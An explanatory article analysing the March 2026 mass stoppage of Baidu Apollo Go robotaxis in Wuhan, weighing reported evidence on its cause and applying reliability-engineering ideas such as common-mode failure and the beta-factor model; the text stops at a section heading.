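# The Wuhan Apollo Go robotaxi outage as a common-mode failure

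## What happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026

On the evening of Tuesday 31 March 2026, about 100 driverless taxis stopped simultaneously in Wuhan, a city of more than 12 million people in central China. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the taxi service of the Chinese internet and AI company Baidu. Many stopped in live traffic lanes, some on elevated expressways, and some passengers waited nearly two hours for help. Other vehicles ran into the back of stationary taxis, though police reported no injuries. The event is often dated to April because the police announced a preliminary finding of "system failure" on 1 April.

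Apollo Go's earlier reported accidents involved single cars. In August 2025, for example, one of its taxis fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. AP (2026) described the Wuhan outage as the first reported mass shutdown of robotaxis in China. A hundred cars rarely break down independently in one evening, so most commentators assumed that something the cars shared had failed. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many units fail in the same way at about the same time because of one shared cause.

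### Robotaxis and the systems behind them

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no human driver in the car. Apollo Go's cars operate at Level 4 on the 0-to-5 scale that the engineering body SAE International uses to grade driving automation. At Level 4, the automation does not need a human to take over as long as the car stays within set areas and conditions. A driver-assistance system in a private car can hand control back to the driver, but a Level 4 taxi has to deal with its own faults or get help from outside.

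Much of that help comes through the operator's back end, meaning the servers, networks and control rooms that all its vehicles share. The newsletter Tech Brew describes the usual arrangement as a centralised cloud with common systems for routing, navigation and remote assistance. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises or authorises the vehicle while it drives itself, whereas in remote driving that person steers, brakes and accelerates it in real time. A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a Level 4 vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue.

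Baidu launched Apollo Go in 2021 and began business in Wuhan in May 2022, according to the China Daily report *Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis* (Liu and Chen, 2026). Wuhan was an obvious choice because it was one of the first Chinese cities to pilot connected vehicles together with "smart" road infrastructure. Baidu (2026) reported that Apollo Go provided 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the fourth quarter of 2025, with a weekly peak above 300,000, and had provided more than 20 million rides in total by February 2026.

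The size of the Wuhan fleet is less certain than most coverage of the outage implies. Tech Brew puts it at over 1,000 cars, which would make it Baidu's largest. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) gives the same number for late 2024, but only in an AI-generated summary attached to the article. AP reported "hundreds" of cars in Wuhan and more than 1,000 for the whole company. The lower figure may be out of date, since Fortune (2024) reported over 500 Baidu robotaxis in the city in August 2024, with another 1,000 planned by the end of that year.

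Ride numbers give a rough check on the fleet size. Baidu's busiest week, with 300,000 rides, averaged about 43,000 a day across all cities. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the later return of the service, gives a peak of 20 rides per car per day in Wuhan. If cars in every city worked at that rate, Baidu would have needed more than 2,000 of them, and more still at a lower rate. A Wuhan fleet of over 1,000 fits within that total and is the better figure to use. The cars also served a large area, which FintecDaily gives as 3,000 square kilometres.

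### The evening, in order

The first cars seem to have stopped shortly before anyone called the police. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* gives the two accounts with the most usable times. A woman surnamed Zhou boarded a robotaxi at around 20:30. The car kept displaying prompts that there was a problem and that she should not open the door, and after more than ten minutes it suddenly stopped on an elevated road. A man surnamed Lu, whose car had stopped in the middle of the Third Ring Road, told the outlet at around 22:40 that he had been stuck for nearly two hours. Both cars probably stopped between 20:40 and 20:55.

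At 20:57 the city's 122 line, the emergency number for traffic incidents, began to receive calls about Apollo Go cars stuck in the road. It is unclear whether the cars stopped within seconds of each other or over a quarter of an hour, because the passengers' times are approximate and people who called the police may have noticed a stationary car well after it stopped. Baidu's own records would show when each car stopped, but as of September 2026 the company had not publicly explained what set off the failure, FintecDaily reported.

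The cars stopped on major roads and elevated expressways. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, reported that some stood in fast lanes or in the centre of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a July retrospective from the technology section of the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网科技), lists the second and third ring roads among the places affected. A ring road in a Chinese city is typically an elevated road for fast traffic, without traffic lights. Drivers there do not expect a stationary car, and a passenger who gets out has no pavement to step onto. One passenger's taxi, however, stopped after turning a corner shortly into the trip, which suggests it was on an ordinary street.

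Traffic police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went out to the cars. According to TechNode, they dealt with the cars one at a time, getting the passengers out and towing the vehicles away. Officers did not reach Lu until about 23:00, two hours after the first calls, and brought an Apollo Go driver with them. Traffic police who happened to be passing helped Zhou get out. By the early hours of 1 April, the teams had moved all the passengers to safety and traffic was returning to normal.

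Around the same time, the police issued their statement on the social network Weibo. They said they had received successive reports from 20:57 that multiple Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of the road. They also said that officers and company staff had dealt with the scene, that all passengers had left the cars safely and that nobody was hurt. Their preliminary judgement was a system failure, and they were still investigating. They did not specify which system had failed, which could have been the software in the cars, a server or the network between them.

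Baidu did not respond to Reuters or Bloomberg and had no immediate comment for AP. When City News Service called customer service, the representative said they knew of no widespread malfunction and offered to look into it if given a vehicle number. Later on 1 April, customer service confirmed that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan.

### What passengers met inside the cars

Of the passengers whose accounts were published, the one who had the least trouble spoke to the Chinese outlet Red Star News and is quoted at length by FintecDaily. The ride was jerky from the start, although the route was correct. After the car stopped, the screen displayed a message that the driving system had a fault, that staff would arrive in an estimated five minutes, and that the passenger should stay inside with the seat belt fastened. Ten minutes later nobody had come. The passenger pressed the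 SOS button on the ceiling and reached an agent within ten to twenty seconds. The agent blamed a network fault, confirmed that staff were on their way, and offered a refund if the passenger wanted to get out. The door button worked, and the passenger left on foot.

According to City News Service, Lu recorded a video in which his calls to the number on the rear-seat screen repeatedly cut off automatically. He eventually got through on the company's regular hotline, where an agent promised him a specialist. After waiting nearly an hour for one, he called the police. Meanwhile, lorries were passing at speed on both sides of the car.

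For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a report in the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger named Lu Guanggu, evidently the same man. According to the report, the app kept showing his trip as active. About half an hour after the car stopped, an automated voice in it attributed the disruption to a "network issue". The trip took nearly two hours instead of about 20 minutes.

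The two accounts of Lu's evening do not fully agree. He told City News Service that the SOS system was useless and that police and a company driver escorted him off the elevated road. In Wang's report, the car pulled off the main carriageway only after the SOS system had responded. Both can be true if the button failed at first and worked later. If Wang's report is right, at least one car could still move out of the traffic once someone answered the SOS call.

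Zhou called through both the car's emergency contact and the app, but for a long time nobody answered. When an agent picked up, she too was told that a specialist was coming, but none had arrived an hour and a half later. Information Age (2026), an Australian technology magazine, translated a similar account that a passenger posted on the Chinese social network Rednote. This passenger started calling at 21:00, could not get through at first, and then spoke to several agents who each claimed to have sent somebody. After 22:30 the company cancelled the order while the passenger was still in the car, on an overpass among dump trucks. A college student told Wired that reaching an agent took 30 minutes and that help never came.

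凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), an ifeng news item from August, mentions a man whose emergency calls from the car all cut off and who needed more than 20 attempts to reach the hotline. This may well be Lu again. The published accounts come from a handful of people, some of whom probably appear more than once, and passengers with the worst experiences had the most reason to talk to reporters. The accounts therefore cannot show what share of the emergency buttons failed. TechNode's statement that "the in-car SOS buttons failed" is too broad, because at least one passenger got an answer in seconds. Passengers also could not tell a dead line from a busy one.

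The evidence suggests that passengers stayed in the cars because of where the cars had stopped, although many headlines called them "trapped", which could imply that the doors had locked. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report, Li and Woo (2026) cite a traffic officer who explained that the doors could be opened but that some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Lu said the same of his own car. Zhou also had on-screen advice to keep the door shut, which was sensible on an elevated road but left her dependent on staff who did not come.

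The company also compensated passengers unevenly. It offered a refund to the passenger who got out on foot. Lu received a free ride, another free trip and two 20-yuan vouchers (about US$3 each), which he considered inadequate for the lost time and distress. Zhou paid the full fare, and customer service did not mention compensation to her.

### Collisions

Several moving vehicles hit stationary robotaxis from behind. TechNode reported multiple rear-end collisions, which made the congestion worse, and 凤凰网科技's July retrospective says they happened because drivers behind could not swerve in time. Wang refers to online videos of cars hitting the back of stopped taxis, and the journalist Zeyi Yang posted one such clip on 1 April.

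No source gives the number of collisions. The summary attached to Caixin Global's article calls them minor, consistent with the police report that nobody was hurt, which no later account has contradicted. The absence of injuries is still a poor measure of the danger. The cars stood on fast roads after dark, some for two hours, with people sitting in the back, and the cars in these collisions were hit from behind. Their flashing hazard lights will have helped, and the congestion may have too, since queueing traffic moves slowly.

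### How many cars stopped

Published counts run from "dozens" to "hundreds" and vary considerably in quality. TechNode attributes "dozens" to witnesses and passengers, and Zeyi Yang, who had interviewed a passenger, used the same word. Anyone on the road that night could see only one stretch of it, so "dozens" is best read as a minimum.

The range of 80 to 100 comes from a July retrospective by 凤凰网科技 (ifeng), published a hundred days after the event. The retrospective gives no source for the range, though it sounds more precise than the other figures. Information Age wrote that the malfunction had stalled "hundreds" of robotaxis, also without a source. No other report supports a number that high, and it may be a loose rendering of "more than 100".

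Li and Woo attribute the figure of "at least 100" cars to a traffic police officer who spoke in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. AP gives nearly the same number, "more than 100", but credits it to the police statement. This is probably a mistake, because the statement, as other outlets quote it, refers only to "multiple" cars. Liu and Chen noted on the afternoon of 1 April that there had been no official announcement of how many vehicles or passengers were involved. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, also describes the number as unclear.

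The officer's figure is the best supported of these. It came from a member of the force that was clearing the roads, within a day of the event, and it is at the top of the range that ifeng later printed. But it is one officer's remark to a camera, and the police never issued it as a formal count. It may also be low, because the police learned about cars that blocked traffic or had frightened passengers inside, and people might not have reported an empty taxi stopped in a quiet side street. "About 100" is a fair summary if the uncertainty is stated with it.

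A hundred cars is about a tenth of a fleet of over 1,000. (If AP's "hundreds" were right and the Wuhan fleet numbered, say, 500, it would be a fifth.) That seems inconsistent with the descriptions in some outlets, such as Caixin Global's "fleet-wide disruption". The phrase could still be accurate, because the relevant comparison is with the cars on the road at about 21:00, and some of the fleet will have been charging, under repair or parked. Nobody has published the number of cars on the road at that time.

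If 1,000 cars each made ten trips a day, half the peak rate, and each trip occupied a car for half an hour, including the drive to the pickup point, the fleet would be busy for 5,000 car-hours a day. On average, about 200 cars would be busy at a time, probably more in the evening than at four in the morning. On these assumptions, the outage stopped at most half of the working cars. This estimate is rough because the inputs are guesses, and a slow Tuesday or a large number of uncounted stops would change it considerably.

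The missing number of cars in service affects what kind of fault to look for. If 110 cars were in service and 100 of them stopped, nearly every working car in the city depended on whatever failed. If 400 were in service, about 300 kept driving, and an explanation has to account for them too. The cars that stopped might have run a different software version, connected through a different server or mobile network, or been in one part of the city. Baidu's dispatch records would show how many cars were in service at 20:57 and which of them stopped.

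## What is known about the cause

As of early December 2026, neither the Wuhan authorities nor Baidu appears to have published an explanation of why the cars stopped. The official position is still the traffic police's preliminary finding of system failure, made in the early hours of 1 April. Everything more specific comes from customer-service agents, from outside experts who reasoned from news reports, or from articles that name no source. In most of these accounts, the cars stopped because they lost their connection to Baidu's back end. The accounts are less independent than they look, because many may be based on the same few remarks from the first two days.

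### The official findings

The police's preliminary finding was a 系统故障 ("system failure"), a phrase that rules out very little. Some coverage played down that the finding was preliminary. Reuters opened its report by stating without qualification that a "system failure" caused the outage, and noted only further down that the investigation was continuing. Caixin Global more carefully wrote of a suspected failure. On 3 April the authorities were still investigating the exact cause, according to the China Daily report *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026).

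The police reached their finding within hours, while Apollo Go staff were working beside them on the roads. Traffic officers at the scene could not inspect Baidu's servers, so they probably either got the explanation from the company or inferred it from the number of stationary cars. If it came from the company, the police finding adds little to what Baidu's staff were telling passengers.

On 2 April a Wuhan transport bureau employee told reporters that the relevant departments had begun a full investigation into the root cause and were making the company correct its faults. FintecDaily reports that the bureau also promised to publish the conclusions in an official notice, but none seems to have appeared. Bloomberg reported on 29 April, in an article carried by The Edge Singapore, that the local investigation was still under way and that Baidu had yet to comment on the cause. In late August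 a Chinese news outlet sent Apollo Go questions about its corrections in Wuhan and had received no reply when it published.

The most recent coverage adds nothing about the cause. *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), reports local officials' November reply to residents who had asked about the service. As reported, the reply covers road tests and a staged return to commercial service but does not mention the cause. That month, the *Entity: Baidu* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still listed only a "reported system failure".

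Officials presumably know more about the fault than they have published. Apollo Go's cars returned to some Wuhan roads in August after months of corrections, and the city is unlikely to have allowed this without some private account of what went wrong. But nobody has published what Baidu corrected either. A description of the repair would be almost as informative as a description of the fault, because adding a second mobile connection to each car would suggest a different problem from changing how maps are released.

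### What Baidu told passengers and investors

Baidu's only explanation reached the public through customer service. An agent told the passenger quoted by Red Star News that a network fault was to blame, and an automated voice in Lu's car mentioned a "network issue". Agents also told local media that the problem was linked to network abnormalities, according to EVMagz (2026), an electric-vehicle news site.

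Three channels gave the same explanation, though all three could have used a single script. Customer service agents were also unreliable that day on simpler matters. Wang reported in Jiemian News that agents said operations in Wuhan had resumed, and EVMagz repeated the claim, although Apollo Go had stopped taking orders across the city.

"Network" could also refer to the public mobile network or the connections inside Baidu's data centres, or it could mean only that an agent's computer could not reach the car. A car that gets no reply to its messages may be unable to distinguish a failed mobile link from a failed server, and might report a network fault in both cases. The message on the Red Star News passenger's screen, that the driving system was abnormal, is no more specific.

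The agent who took that passenger's call asked about the trip before giving the explanation. An agent with a live view of the car would already know its trip, so perhaps the support desk had lost its live view of the cars too. The question may also have been a routine check of the caller's identity.

On Baidu's earnings call of 18 May, its chief executive, Robin Li, came closest to a public comment. He told investors that Apollo Go had met "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" and that the company handled such situations with rigour (Benzinga, *Full Transcript*, 2026). He did not mention Wuhan in this passage, and in the same remarks he called the service's safety record industry-leading.

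If Li did have the outage in mind, the wording favours a cause that depends on fleet size, such as a server that slows down under too many connections, over a broken mobile network, which would strand ten cars as easily as a thousand. But Li may have meant only that a fault matters more when many cars share it. Ride numbers also give little support to a simple overload. Apollo Go provided 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, or about 35,600 a day, slightly fewer than the 37,000 a day of the previous quarter and well below that quarter's busiest week. The back end had therefore handled more rides before, although these are company-wide averages and the load in Wuhan that Tuesday evening could have been unusual.

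Later statements were no more informative. Li claimed in November that robotaxis are about ten times safer than human drivers, and Baidu's third-quarter report referred to an "excellent safety record", according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC…* (2026), an article on a car-industry news site. Huxiu noticed that Baidu's report did not mention Wuhan in its account of robotaxi progress.

### Expert inference, and how it became fact

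The most detailed explanation from a named person came from Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai who specialises in connected vehicles. Zhu told Jiemian News that a communication failure between the cars and the back end was a likelier cause than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars had stopped simultaneously. 新闻眼's *萝卜快跑“趴窝”三个月后，小鹏、吉利为何加速入场？* (2026), an article on the portal Sina, gives a longer version from an interview with the Chinese outlet Caiwen. In that version, Zhu argued that the network had failed rather than the cars. He said the link between car and cloud broke, a safety mechanism took effect, and the cars in the area of the network fault stopped together.

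Zhu knows the field, and this explanation is sensible, but Zhu offered it only as probable. Nothing in either interview suggests that Zhu had seen Baidu's data. The fact that the cars stopped at the same time is strong evidence against a hundred separate breakdowns, but it is weaker support for Zhu's explanation, because a faulty map that takes effect everywhere at once, or a command that reaches every car, would also stop them together.

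Industry insiders told The Paper that the cars probably encountered something unexpected and their safety self-check stopped them. The insiders did not say what the unexpected event was.

Earlier reports hedged about the cause, but ifeng's July retrospective states as fact, without giving a source, that communication between the cars and the cloud platform broke down and triggered a "minimal risk strategy". An ifeng news item from August instead reports a "cloud system fault", which is a different claim, since a cloud service can fail while every connection to it works. FintecDaily also refers to a large-scale cloud fault, but reports in the same sentence that Baidu has not disclosed what caused it.

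No new evidence appeared between April and July to explain the added confidence. These articles most likely repeat Zhu's inference or the agents' remarks, so treating them as separate confirmations would count the same evidence several times.

A new national safety standard for automated driving does not show that investigators found a lost connection in Wuhan. According to Wang Tiemei (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, the final draft, completed on 16 June, requires a car to reach safety with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. ifeng presents this as the test that Apollo Go must now pass. The drafters may have sharpened the wording after the outage, but FintecDaily reports that the industry ministry had already put a draft out for comment in February, before the outage happened.

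### The trigger and the response

Much of the confusion comes from failing to separate the trigger from the response. The trigger is whatever broke that evening, and the response is what the cars were programmed to do next, which was to stop where they were. A Level 4 car steers and brakes with its own computers, so it is physically able to keep driving after losing contact with a server, but its designers decided that it should stop.

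The cars' response is much better documented than its trigger. Hazard lights were flashing, screens displayed instructions to stay seated, and the doors opened when a passenger pressed the button. The cars therefore had power and working computers, and were almost certainly carrying out a programmed stop. The insiders' account in The Paper describes this response but does not identify the trigger. Articles that attribute the outage to a "safety mechanism" explain why the cars did not crash, but not what triggered the mechanism.

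Passengers' accounts also suggest that the trouble began before the cars stopped. Zhou's screen displayed warnings for some time before the car halted, and the Red Star News passenger found the ride jerky from the start. This would fit an intermittent connection or a service that slowed down before it failed. However, two recollections are weak evidence, and the jerky start may have been normal.

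The places where the cars stopped are another clue. Cars can be programmed to stop after a certain time without contact, or they can stop because they meet a confusing situation, request remote help and get no response. Requests for help should cluster at roadworks, awkward junctions and badly parked lorries. On the evening of 31 March, however, many cars stopped in the through lanes of expressways, where they usually have little need for help. A general rule about lost contact, or a fault that the cars detected in themselves, explains that pattern better than a hundred separate requests going unanswered.

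The conflicting accounts of Lu's rescue also bear on the cause. If his car left the main carriageway under its own control, its sensors and driving software were working, and it had been waiting for an instruction or permission from outside. But the company driver who came with the police could have moved it manually.

### Comparing the candidate causes

Four kinds of technical fault could have produced the outage. The table compares the expected effects of each with what people observed. Malicious interference is a fifth possible cause, but an attacker would have to cause one of these four faults, so an attack would have few distinctive effects.

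| | Lost mobile network | Failed back-end service | Faulty software or map release | Mistaken stop command | Observed in Wuhan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Stops within minutes, as each car notices the lost link | Stops within minutes, or over a longer period if the service fails gradually | Stops spread out, unless the release takes effect everywhere at once | Stops within seconds | Two passengers' cars probably stopped between 20:40 and 20:55; exact times unknown |
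| Share of cars | Those in one area or on one mobile operator | Those that rely on the failed service | Those with the new version, or on the faulty part of the map | Those that the command addresses | About 100; number in service unknown |
| Other cities | Normal, unless the operator has a national fault | Normal only if Wuhan has its own servers | Normal for a Wuhan map fault; at risk from a software fault | Normal, unless the command includes them | No reports of a mass stop elsewhere that evening |
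| Other users of the network | Phones and other devices lose service | Normal | Normal | Normal | Passengers could phone the police and the company |
| Emergency line in the car | Dead | Works if calls take a separate route, with long waits | Works, with long waits | Works, with long waits | An agent answered one call within seconds; other calls cut off or went unanswered |
| Recovery | Quick once the network returns, if cars may restart themselves | Quick after the repair, unless staff must reset each car | Slow, because cars need the old version back | Quick once staff cancel the command | Staff cleared cars one at a time until the early hours |

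A general failure of the mobile network seems the least likely of these causes. Passengers called the police and the company from the roads where the cars had stopped, and a network outage across part of the city would have drawn complaints from far more people than the passengers of a hundred taxis. At least one car's own emergency call also went through about ten minutes after the car stopped.

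A narrower network fault is still possible. Companies with many connected vehicles often buy a separate data service from a mobile operator, and that service can fail while ordinary phones on the same masts keep working. The cars' emergency calls might use yet another route. Such a fault would stop cars anywhere in the city, whereas in Zhu's version they would stop within one affected area.

Reports of where the cars stopped do not settle this, because nobody has published a map of the stops and reporters naturally list busy roads, where a stationary car causes a jam. The Sina article names the Third Ring Road and two bridges, Taizihu and Baishazhou, both in the south-west of the city, which looks like a cluster, but ifeng also lists the Second Ring Road.

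It would also help to know whether other companies' connected vehicles in Wuhan lost contact that evening. The Australian site CarExpert reports that the robotaxi companies Pony.ai and WeRide kept operating in China despite Apollo Go's suspension, but that was after the outage.

A failed back-end service fits more of the observations, because it would leave phones working and could stop cars on many roads at once. It also accounts for the word "network", because a car that gets no reply from a server appears to be disconnected. If only part of the fleet stopped, as the rough estimate of cars in service suggests, the cars may have been divided between several servers, one of which failed. The absence of reports from other cities would mean that Wuhan had its own servers, or that cars elsewhere responded differently to the same loss of service.

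Lost server connections have stranded robotaxis before. In 2022, cars belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, lost contact with the company's servers in San Francisco at least four times within a couple of months and could not move for long periods. Nearly 60 cars lost contact on 28 June, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that draws on reporting by Wired. Cruise used a different system from Apollo Go's, so these incidents show only that a lost server connection can strand a robotaxi fleet.

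A faulty release is more plausible than Zhu's doubts about the driving software suggest. Apollo Go had already suspended service in Wuhan in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily. A fault in the Wuhan map would not affect other cities, and it would explain a message about the driving system more directly than a lost connection would. The agents' references to the network count against a faulty release, as does the timing, since a company would not normally change the software of cars carrying passengers at nine in the evening. However, a map or setting that cars fetch from a server as they drive could still change at any time.

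A software release could also have broken the back end itself. New server software is a common cause of cloud outages, and from the road the result would look like any other server failure. Baidu had announced the start of driverless commercial service in Dubai the day before the outage, and such a launch can involve changes to shared systems. Nobody has produced evidence of a connection, and the timing may well be a coincidence.

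Little supports the idea that a mistaken stop command caused the outage. Such a command should halt cars abruptly, without the earlier warnings that Zhou described, and staff could cancel it quickly unless each car then needed a manual restart. "Network fault" would also be an odd description of it. It is more plausible that operators or an automatic monitor could no longer track the cars and stopped them deliberately as a precaution. The command would then be a response to a monitoring failure, and investigators would still have to find out what caused that failure.

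No official or company statement has alleged malicious interference. Baidu did go to the police after the outage, but Wang Tiemei's article connects this with malicious complaints and false stories about the company online, which it blames partly on paid posters. Apollo Go's user terms have listed hacking among the known risks since August, alongside power cuts and lost communications, but this is routine in such a list. The preliminary finding of system failure does not exclude an attack, since an attack could have caused the failure, but there is no positive evidence of one.

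The slow recovery is only weak evidence about which of these causes is right. Staff spent hours clearing the cars one by one. The fault could have lasted that long, but Baidu could equally have repaired it in minutes and then needed a person to check each stopped car before it could drive again. The decision to suspend the whole Wuhan service for months is more informative. It suggests that the problem was not in another company's mobile network, because Baidu would have had good reason to say so if it had traced the problem there. According to Wang Tiemei, services in several other cities also stopped for corrections in the following weeks. Baidu or its regulators may have thought the weakness extended beyond Wuhan, or they may just have been cautious after a very public failure.

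The most likely trigger is a fault in the back end or in its connection to the mobile network. A faulty map or software release is the next most likely, and may have caused the back-end fault. A general mobile outage and a simple mistaken command are both unlikely. This ranking depends heavily on a few passengers' accounts and on the absence of certain reports, and one good technical document could overturn it.

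### Records that would settle the question

The cars' logs would be the most useful evidence. An automated car normally records when it last exchanged messages with its servers and which fault code made it stop. If all the cars lost contact before any fault code appeared, the connection or the back end failed first. If the fault codes appeared while the cars were still exchanging messages with the servers, the problem lay in the software or the map. A stop command would appear in the logs as a message received, and Baidu's servers should have a matching record of who or what sent it.

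Baidu's record of changes to its systems on 31 March would show whether anyone released software, a map or a new setting shortly before 20:40. The mobile operator could determine without Baidu's help whether the cars' SIM cards stayed connected, which would distinguish a network fault from a server fault. Baidu's dispatch records would also help, because the fault probably lay in something that the stranded cars shared and the cars still driving lacked.

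## Common-mode failure: how one fault can stop many vehicles

Reliability engineers can classify the Wuhan outage without knowing exactly what broke, because the classification depends mainly on how the stops were connected. Much of their vocabulary comes from nuclear power. A reactor may have spare pumps in case one fails, but a fault that disables all the pumps at once removes that protection. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, dates the first guidance on modelling such faults to the US nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

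### Common cause and common mode

After five decades, the field still has no standard definition of common-cause failure. The term means different things to different people, according to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal Nuclear Safety. Rausand and Lundteigen list several definitions. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 2004 definition covers two or more components that are in a failed state at the same time, or within a short interval, as a direct result of a shared cause. The definition in IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, is narrower. It requires that the failures occur in separate channels (parallel sets of equipment that do the same job) of one system and make the whole system fail.

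The carmakers' standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually known as ISO 26262, defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements resulting directly from a single event or root cause, inside or outside those elements. A common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the elements also fail in the same manner. If a flooded cellar stopped a building's lift, put out its lights and cut off its phones, that would be a common-cause failure but not a common-mode one, because the three systems failed in different ways.

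Components that fail in the same way can defeat a safety check that compares them. In one of ISO's examples, a system compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, their readings stay within 5 °C of each other and the system keeps running. ISO adds that how similar the failures must be to count as common-mode depends on the context.

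The cars in Wuhan stopped in the road with their power on, and these failures were similar enough to count as one mode. Emergency calls also cut off, and the support desk apparently lost its live view of the cars. Those failures may have had the same cause, but they are different modes. If one fault caused all of them, the evening's failures together were a common-cause failure, and the stopping of the cars was the common-mode part of it.

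ISO wrote its definition for elements within one vehicle's systems, so applying it to Wuhan means treating the fleet as the system and each car as an element. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive, fits the outage more easily because it is not limited to backup equipment. It requires that a single underlying defect leave several items unable to perform as required within some critical period. The failures must not result from a cascade, and the system must lose a major part of its ability to function.

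Smith and Watson's critical period for an aircraft would be the length of a flight. For a taxi fleet, a sensible choice is the time staff need to clear a stopped car, since stops further apart than that do not need the same staff at once. Clearing cars in Wuhan took hours, and the two stops with usable times probably happened within 15 minutes of each other. The outage also suspended the city's service for months. The definition also requires a single underlying defect, which nobody outside Baidu and the authorities can confirm.

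Rausand's slides, *Common Cause Failures*, split a shared cause into two parts. The root cause explains why an item failed, and the coupling factor explains why several items failed together. Coupling factors are similarities, such as the same software, procedures, maintenance staff or location. The root cause in Wuhan is unknown, but some of the coupling is obvious, because the cars had the same operator and responded in the same way. A repair can remove the root cause and leave the coupling in place. If Baidu corrected a bad server setting, for example, a different fault in the same server could still stop the same cars.

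### Failures that look similar

Two failures are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability of both is then the product of the two probabilities, so if each of two cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stalling in any given hour, both will stall in the same hour about once in a million hours. If a common cause can stall both cars, they will stall together more often than that, and multiplying the probabilities underestimates the risk.

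A cascading failure spreads from one unit to the next. Rausand describes how the first item to fail shifts its load onto nearby items, which then fail and shift their load in turn. Power lines can fail this way. On a road, a stalled robotaxi could block a lane and trap the robotaxi behind it. That cannot explain most of the Wuhan stops, which were on different ring roads and bridges. However, a cascade among Baidu's servers could have ended with all the cars stopping. ISO notes that a cascading failure can be the root cause of a common-cause failure.

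A system can be overloaded without any part of it breaking. A hotline with ten agents can work as designed and still leave 90 of 100 simultaneous callers waiting. More agents would shorten the wait, whereas running more copies of a faulty server program only duplicates the fault. An overload can also cause a common-mode failure if too many connections make a server stop responding to any of the cars that rely on it.

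A single point of failure is a part that can stop the whole system by failing on its own. It is a feature of the design, present even when nothing goes wrong. A University of Idaho textbook chapter, *Common cause failures*, describes common-cause failure as undermining redundancy by creating a single point of failure. That is a useful way to think about a shared server, but a fleet can also fail together without a single point of failure. For example, the same bug could stop a thousand cars on the same date even if each has its own computer and they share no central part. Similarly, a backup server protects against a burnt-out power supply in the first server but not against a bad release installed on both.

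### Why chance cannot explain the outage

Baidu has not published how often its cars stall, so all the rates in the following calculations are illustrative. Suppose that 1,000 cars are on the road and that each has a 0.001 probability of stalling in any given hour, independently of the others. The fleet then has one stall an hour on average. The probability of exactly 100 stalls in an hour is

C(1000, 100) × 0.001¹⁰⁰ × 0.999⁹⁰⁰.

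The first term, the number of ways to choose which 100 cars stall, is about 6 × 10¹³⁹, and the second is 10⁻³⁰⁰. The result is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹, and including the chance of more than 100 stalls barely changes it. For comparison, the universe is about 10¹⁴ hours old.

The conclusion holds even if the assumed stall rate is wrong. If each car had a one-in-twenty chance of stalling every hour, the fleet would average 50 stalls an hour, too many for any company to run a taxi service. Even then, 100 or more independent stalls would occur in the same hour only about once in a million years. With fewer cars in service, this would be even less likely.

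This rules out independent stalls, but it does not prove that one component broke. A violent storm could also be the shared cause, though on the original figures it would have to raise every car's chance of stalling a hundredfold to produce 100 stalls in an hour. FintecDaily mentions a real case of an outside cause from December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights and Waymo's robotaxis stopped.

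The Wuhan stops look more like the result of a sudden event, which reliability engineers call a shock, than of gradual stress. In Rausand's example of gradual stress, rising humidity in a room makes every gas detector more likely to fail, but the failures may be far apart in time. Stress of that kind would not normally stop cars across a city within minutes.

### The beta-factor model

The most common way to put numbers on shared failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each unit's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a shared part. Beta (β) is the shared fraction:

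β = shared failure rate ÷ total failure rate.

At a stall rate of 0.001 per hour, a car stalls about once every 1,000 hours, or nearly nine times a year if it runs around the clock. If 10% of those stalls come from faults that stop every car at once, the whole fleet stops about once every 10,000 hours, or every 14 months. If only 1% do, the fleet stops about every 11 years. The average number of stalls per car is the same in both cases.

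Those two percentages are within the range that engineers use for industrial equipment. IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions for estimating beta. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, it gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves, and 0.5% to 5% for the computers between them. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 scores a design on eight points, including separation, similarity and staff training. Its range is wider, from about 0.1% for the best possible marks to 30% for the worst.

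Neither checklist is suitable for a robotaxi fleet without changes. Both were written for small groups of backup equipment, and Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores in IEC 61508 seem arbitrary and are unexplained. The checklists still indicate what keeps beta low, largely physical separation and differences in design. Cars that run the same software and rely on the same back end would score poorly on both. There seems to be no public estimate of beta for any robotaxi fleet.

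### Shocks that stop only some of the cars

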